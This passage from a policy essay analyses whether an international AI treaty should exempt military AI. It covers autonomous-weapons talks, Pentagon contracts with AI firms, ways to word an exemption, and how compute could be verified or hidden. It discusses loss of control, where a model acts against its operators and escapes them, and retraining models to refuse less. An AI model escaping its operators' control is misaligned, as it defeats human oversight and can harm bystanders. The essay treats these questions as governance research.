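Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone furthest. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on them with 166 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. A similar text in 2025 received 156 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The 2025 text refers to "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. It also notes the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

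The negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In a UN transcript of a later meeting, the chair of their expert group says it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 countries had agreed on a definition of these weapons and called this a first step towards treaty talks.

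On 21 November, a UN arms review conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covered these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but this majority could not adopt a mandate because the conference decides by consensus.

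The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft "an international instrument". Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the experts can now write provisions, but a state that opposes binding rules can block them in 2028 as it did in 2026.

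Summits on the responsible military use of AI have had less success in keeping the major powers together. The first met in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a non-binding plan, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The United States also issued its own political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states have joined. Under it, armed forces should test their AI systems, train the people who use them and keep the systems under responsible human command.

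If military AI is left to these separate talks, it will therefore have no binding treaty until 2028 at the earliest, and probably later. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave much of it unregulated. A civilian AI treaty would exclude an army's model for planning a campaign or breaking into computer networks because it is military, and an autonomous weapons treaty would cover that model only if it also selected targets and fired at them.

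### Should an AI treaty cover only civilians?

Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme for civilian AI. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country that wanted access to these markets would have to regulate its own AI developers.

The best argument for leaving armed forces out of an AI agreement is that governments might accept it. Inspectors could examine a company's safety tests without learning how an air force plans its missions, and a country could join without first trusting its rivals' armed forces. Civil aviation and shipping both developed nearly worldwide rules by leaving armed forces out. If negotiators had insisted on regulating air forces in 1944, there might have been no Chicago Convention. Governments in Geneva could not agree even to negotiate a binding treaty on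 one class of weapon, which also supports the argument.

Critics reply that aviation is a poor comparison. An unsafe military aircraft mainly endangers its crew and people nearby, so civil aviation rules still work even if air forces ignore them. If the danger is that developers could lose control of a very capable model, that danger is much the same whether a company or an army trains it. Civilian limits could also push the riskiest work into defence programmes, where outsiders see the least of it. A country worried about this would have a reason to start its own military programme, so a treaty meant to slow competition might speed it up.

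Some draft AI treaties would cover everyone. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published one that would ban governments as well as companies from any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times that limit, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would also put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, wherever the chips are.

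Supporters of such a treaty can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that armies will accept limits and inspectors. They can add that large AI data centres are easier to find than a small laboratory, because they use a lot of electricity and need specialised chips that only a few manufacturers make. Inspectors might confirm how much computing a military site does without reading its models or data, much as the convention's managed access rules let an inspected country cover secret equipment.

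Chemical weapons treaties may be a poor precedent for AI, because armies gave up gas when they no longer thought it would win wars, and many now expect AI to help them win. Generals who would give up nerve gas if a rival promised to do the same may not give up better intelligence analysis, cyber defence and drones. Verification could also fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound armies too, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, a limit on the calculations used in training will catch fewer of those models.

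Supporters can partly answer the first point. Their treaty would let armies keep using AI and would only ban training models above a certain size, and an army does not benefit from a model it cannot control. This is a good argument if governments believe that such models are near and that nobody could control them. President Trump's rejection of international oversight suggests that the US government, the most important one, either does not believe this or does not think a treaty is the remedy.

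For rules about products, such as chatbots, medical software and hiring systems, a civilian-only treaty looks like the better choice, because it protects people even if armies stay outside it. A civilian-only limit on training very powerful models would leave out some of the most important developers. Full inspection of military programmes seems out of reach for now, so the IAEA's arrangement for submarine fuel may be the most useful model for such a limit. A state would have to give notice before moving computer chips out of civilian oversight, report how many it had moved, and promise not to use them for training runs that the treaty prohibits. Other governments could not verify that promise while the military held the chips, just as the IAEA cannot inspect fuel inside a submarine, but they would know how much computing power was involved.

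## What AI rules would still cover if defence were exempt

An AI treaty that exempted defence could still cover most of the world's AI computing, but it could cover much less if it also exempted the models and data centres that armed forces share with civilians. Shared satellites have already caused disputes at the ITU. The US military routinely uses versions of the same commercial AI models that companies sell to the public.

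### How the US military uses commercial models

In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, an American news outlet, later obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a lawsuit. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the records show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The department now uses AI tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks.

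In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on two levels of classified network. One level, Impact Level 6, holds information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

The department also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Much of its use is for ordinary office work, such as filling in travel forms.

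Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Anthropic's model Claude. But Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War insisted on "any lawful use". In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so customers with such contracts could keep using it for other work.

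The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the department made under two laws. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models, a senior official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

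OpenAI's contract for classified work allows "all lawful purposes" but sets limits on domestic surveillance and on letting the model direct autonomous weapons. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. The military therefore does not fully operate the model it uses.

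The military may also want a different model from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract document showing that the Pentagon sought a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told the Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later.

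All of this evidence is American, and other armed forces may depend less on commercial suppliers.

### Three ways to draft the exemption

A treaty could exempt all AI systems that a military operates, all that serve defence, or only those with an exclusively military use. The EU's AI Act takes the last approach, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across its sample. The paper also notes that governments often do not publish their rules on defence AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether other rules apply to an exempt system.

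An exemption by operator looks simple, because inspectors would only have to establish who runs a system. The treaty would cover a commercial model run by a company, even when soldiers use it, but would exempt a copy of the same model that the defence ministry installed on its own servers. Ministries would then have a reason to stop using company-run services, and they would lose safeguards such as OpenAI's filters if they did.

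It can also be hard to say who the operator is. On a classified network, a cloud provider may own the servers, an AI company may run the safety filters, and soldiers may type the requests. The treaty would have to specify which of them counts as the operator. An army is clearly the operator of a training cluster (a group of linked chips used to train models) that it owns and runs, but the exemption would then be too broad, because it would still cover the cluster if the army rented it to a company training a consumer chatbot.

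An exemption based on purpose would avoid that result, because the rules would still cover the chatbot but not a model that the army trained to plan air raids. But almost anything a defence ministry does serves defence in some way, including the travel forms. Purpose is also hard to apply to training, because a company trains a general model before it knows what every customer will do with it. If the company has already signed a defence contract, it could say that the training run serves defence.

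Under an exclusive-use exemption, a commercial model stays covered when a defence ministry buys access to it, because civilians use it too. An army's computing cluster is exempt until it takes on civilian work. The drafters would have to decide whether the whole cluster then loses its exemption or only the part that civilians use.

The modified copy on a classified network is the hardest case for this rule. Only the military uses the copy, so it would be exempt if the treaty treated it as a separate system. The original training, which gives the copy most of its abilities, would still be covered. But tests of the original would be weak evidence about the copy if the ministry had removed the safeguards they examined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a separate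 limit of 10²³ calculations on further training of an existing model, a tenth of its limit for training a new one. Retraining a model to refuse less could easily stay below the 10²³ limit.

| | Exempt if a military operates it | Exempt if it serves defence | Exempt only if its use is exclusively military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model also sold to a defence ministry | Covered while the company runs it | Covered for civilian uses | Covered |
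| Modified copy on a classified network | Exempt if the military runs it | Exempt | Copy exempt, original training covered |
| Military-owned training cluster | Exempt | Exempt for defence work | Exempt until civilians use it |

The exclusive-use rule would keep the most AI under the rules, but it works better for computers than for models. A government that wants a purely military satellite has to pay for a second satellite. A purely military copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, so a ministry could easily meet the condition. Chips are expensive and can't be copied the way a model can, so they are a better basis for the exemption.

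### A toy calculation

These figures are invented to show how the wording changes the result. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power. Civilians alone use 70, civilians and armed forces share 20, and armed forces alone use 10.

If the treaty exempts only computers with an exclusively military use, it covers 90 units, the 70 with no military use and the 20 with shared use. If it exempts any computer with some military use, it covers only the 70. An exemption based on who operates the computers falls between these figures. If companies run 15 of the shared units and armies run 5, the treaty covers 70 + 15 = 85. If the exemption instead depends on purpose, and half of the work on the shared units is for defence, the treaty covers 70 + 10 = 80.

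These totals assume that nobody changes their behaviour to escape the treaty. Under the rule that exempts any military use, a company with 30 civilian units could use all of them for a small army contract, and coverage would drop from 70 to 40. Under the exclusive-use rule, the company would have to give up its civilian customers to get the same exemption, which few companies could afford.

If states classify their own computers and nobody checks, the treaty guarantees no coverage. It might cover 90 units if every government were honest. But a government could declare 40 civilian units military, reducing coverage to 50, and nothing would stop others from doing the same with the rest.

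Coverage is also a poor measure of safety if one violation is enough to cause a disaster. If a dangerous training run needs 8 units of computing, the armed forces' 10 units are enough, even though the treaty covers 90 per cent of the world's computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a perfect inspection system covers 80 per cent of a country's hardware. It concludes that whether the other 20 per cent matters depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

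Nobody outside the industry could do this calculation with real figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Even knowing a chip's owner and location would not show how much of its work was military, because a cloud company can serve military and civilian customers from the same building.

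### What could replace the duty to prevent interference

Article 48 exempts military radios but still requires them to prevent harmful interference so far as possible. An AI treaty could similarly require exempt systems to prevent some other harm so far as possible.

Cross-border damage is the closest equivalent to harmful interference. For example, an army might be testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, when the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in another country. As with interference, the treaty could define the harm by its effect, so the hospital's government would not have to prove intent. It could also require serious harm, to exclude trivial complaints. Armies would insist on keeping the right to conduct deliberate cyber operations, as they do with jamming, so the duty would mainly protect bystanders.

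The rules could also still cover loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it. This is already a practical concern. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in August 2026. Generals should find a duty to prevent loss of control easier to accept than a limit on jamming, because an uncontrolled model is no use to them. The duty could require armies to test a system in isolation before connecting it to outside networks, and to keep a reliable way of shutting it down.

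Theft of model weights is less like interference. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A theft first harms the army that owned the model, which already has strong reason to guard it. Other countries suffer only if the thief uses the model against them, but they would still have a legitimate interest in how well the army protects it, especially if the army had trained it to refuse very few requests. A minimum security standard would suit this risk better than a rule modelled on interference.

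Damage is the best basis for complaints between states, and loss of control is the best basis for requiring precautions. The rules could require these precautions only "so far as possible", as Article 48 does, but armies would have little excuse for ignoring them, because they choose their tests and security measures months before they use a model.

A counterpart to No. 204 would be simpler to write. Under it, if an army's AI system also served civilians, such as one in a military hospital that treats the public, the civilian rules would apply to that part of its work.

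### Warning other countries about an incident

In AI rules, the duty to assist ships in distress could become a duty to warn other countries when an exempt AI system escapes its operators or somebody steals its weights. The warning could cover only which computers are at risk, how to recognise the system's activity and how to block it, without revealing what the army built the system for.

Unlike a ship answering a distress call, a government that issues this warning admits to an emergency of its own. It may also have to reveal software flaws that its armed forces were saving for their own operations. If the duty applied only "so far as possible", a government would probably use both as reasons to stay silent.

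The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful precedent. It requires states to report an accident at any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, if radioactive material might cross a border and affect another state's safety. Reporting other accidents, such as those with nuclear weapons, is voluntary. An AI treaty could likewise require a brief warning if an incident threatened other countries, and leave the technical details to the government's discretion.

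Radiation alarms abroad can reveal a reactor accident that a government is hiding, but AI has no equivalent yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not today verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and that "maybe" they could after five years of serious work.

### Training runs that leave no trace abroad

A state that suffers radio interference notices it and can usually locate the source, as Lithuania did when it traced jamming to Kaliningrad. A risky training run affects nobody abroad while it is under way, so no other government has anything to complain about. If the resulting model later attacks foreign computers, the victims may not be able to identify the source, because attackers can hide it. It may also be too late for a remedy, because switching off a data centre does not delete copies of the model that have already left it, whereas switching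 off a transmitter ends the interference.

Other governments can look for the data centre itself. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examined how large a facility must be before outsiders can find it. They measure size in H100s, which are AI chips that Nvidia released in 2022. A facility with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a small building in satellite images. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

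These sizes can be compared with the limits in draft AI treaties. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed cap the computing used to train a model, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, it would reach the limits in roughly the following times.

| Number of H100s | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
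|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial cooling | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |

An army could therefore break the strictest limit within a month in an ordinary-looking building. To break the loosest limit within a year, it would need close to 100,000 chips, and other governments would have a good chance of noticing. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it deliberately concealed its facilities. They warn that their estimate of what satellites can detect relies on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

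Finding a data centre would not show how its owner uses it. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one or forecast the weather, and the building looks the same from above in each case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes working out a data centre's use as a large step beyond locating it.

In radio, a state's duty usually begins when another state complains. A similar rule for AI would miss the most worrying military projects, so an AI treaty would need duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as declaring large computing clusters.

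### Why a military might declare its systems

States record military frequencies at the ITU because recording protects them from interference. One country's training run does not slow down another's, so an AI treaty would have to create a benefit for states that register military computing.

Access to chips is the most promising incentive. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the essential manufacturing machines. Members could agree to sell new chips only to countries that declare where their existing ones are, including military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of the broad American export bans, so sellers would also benefit. This offer would attract countries that import their chips. It would do little for the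 United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and less and less for China as it learns to make its own.

The United States and China would care more about each other's declarations. If each listed its military clusters, each would learn roughly how much computing power the other had, and an undeclared cluster would be a violation in itself. A spy or whistleblower would only need to show that the cluster existed, which is much easier than finding out what it was training.

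States could also promise not to sabotage declared sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft borrows a clause from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment the other used to check compliance. A similar promise about data centres would be the closest equivalent to the protection given to a recorded frequency. But it would be of little use in a war, when an enemy could choose targets from the list of sites. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres housed in containers, which inspectors could verify before an army moved them to secret locations.

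A state should lose any benefit it receives under an AI treaty if it refuses to answer reasonable questions. India kept its protected radio entries without saying which satellite used them, and an AI treaty could repeat that mistake if it granted chips or protection based only on a state's declaration.

### Checking an exemption without exposing secrets

An exemption for military AI would let cheats call a forbidden project military, so inspectors would need some way to test that claim. It might still make inspection easier overall, because it would keep inspectors away from the most secret computers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal on an internet forum, says that rules are especially likely to need checks that can withstand determined cheating if they do not exempt military AI.

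Researchers have designed methods for checking what a computer has done without reading the data on it. Harack and colleagues describe one that would work roughly like this:

1. Hardware in a data centre produces a short code from the data that its computers process, including programs and models. The code does not reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code.
2. The state that owns the data centre gives the codes to the other side.
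3. Later, it brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes.
4. A program tests the data against the treaty's rules, and both sides receive only the result.

The codes could come from confidential computing, a set of security features that some AI chips already have, or from separate devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate devices that would tap every cable between the cluster and the outside world and contain no processor that both sides had to trust. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

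Parts of the approach already work in civilian settings. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data without showing the data to each other. But Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would survive a serious attack by the United States or China, so a defence ministry would be unwise to rely on it for state secrets.

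How the exemption is drafted affects how much verification technology a treaty would need. An exemption based on purpose needs the most, because inspectors would have to establish what each computation was for. To prove that a computation was military, an army would have to take its war plans to a neutral data centre, and no army is likely to agree to that. An exemption based on who operates the system needs much less, although a government could hide a military project in a private company or put a company's project under nominal military control.

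An exclusive-use rule can avoid the problem if the state lists the chips in its exempt clusters and inspectors apply the full checks to all its other chips. The state would then not have to prove what its military computers do. Harack argues that a state could use such methods to prove that its civilian computers do only civilian work. Inspectors could confirm the size of the exempt group by counting its chips, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the ways to verify where chips are.

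*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes re-running a computation to check that the state reported it accurately. This would suit civilian clusters, but for a military cluster the state would have to hand over the model and its data.

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million have no clear owner. Inspectors also could not tell from a count what the army had used its chips for. If the treaty banned very large training runs for everyone, they would need some evidence from inside the exempt clusters as well.

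The least intrusive evidence might come from the links between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. Inspectors could check that an army's chips sat in small groups with only slow connections between them. The army could then still run models for its own purposes but would struggle to train a very large one. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on these connections. However, such limits become less effective as developers learn to train models across distant data centres, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will soon work almost as well as training in one place.

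Researchers also disagree about how much the amount of computing matters for military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and calls for checks by several countries instead of self-verification. Baker and colleagues note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks. This is probably true for equipment such as drones, which have to run their software on small chips. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain "limited" even after five years of work. Limits on computing are more useful for the largest general models, which have so far always taken a great many chips to train.

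Suspicions would still arise, and a treaty could handle them much as Resolution 216 does, by letting an international body ask for clarification. Some evidence would be public, such as a company's advertisement for computing time on an "exclusively military" cluster. The body could cite the advertisement, and the government could answer without revealing any military work. A whistleblower's report of a secret training run would be harder to resolve. Harack and colleagues consider sending human inspectors in such cases, but the inspectors would remember any secrets they saw. In the most sensitive cases, they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, which the team considers unworkable in most situations.

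None of this could start immediately. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within about five years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks and warn that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal. The layers that rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

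Governments can make later inspections easier now by building AI data centres away from advanced weapons and other secret equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. An inspector could then count the chips in a military data centre without seeing secret weapons nearby.
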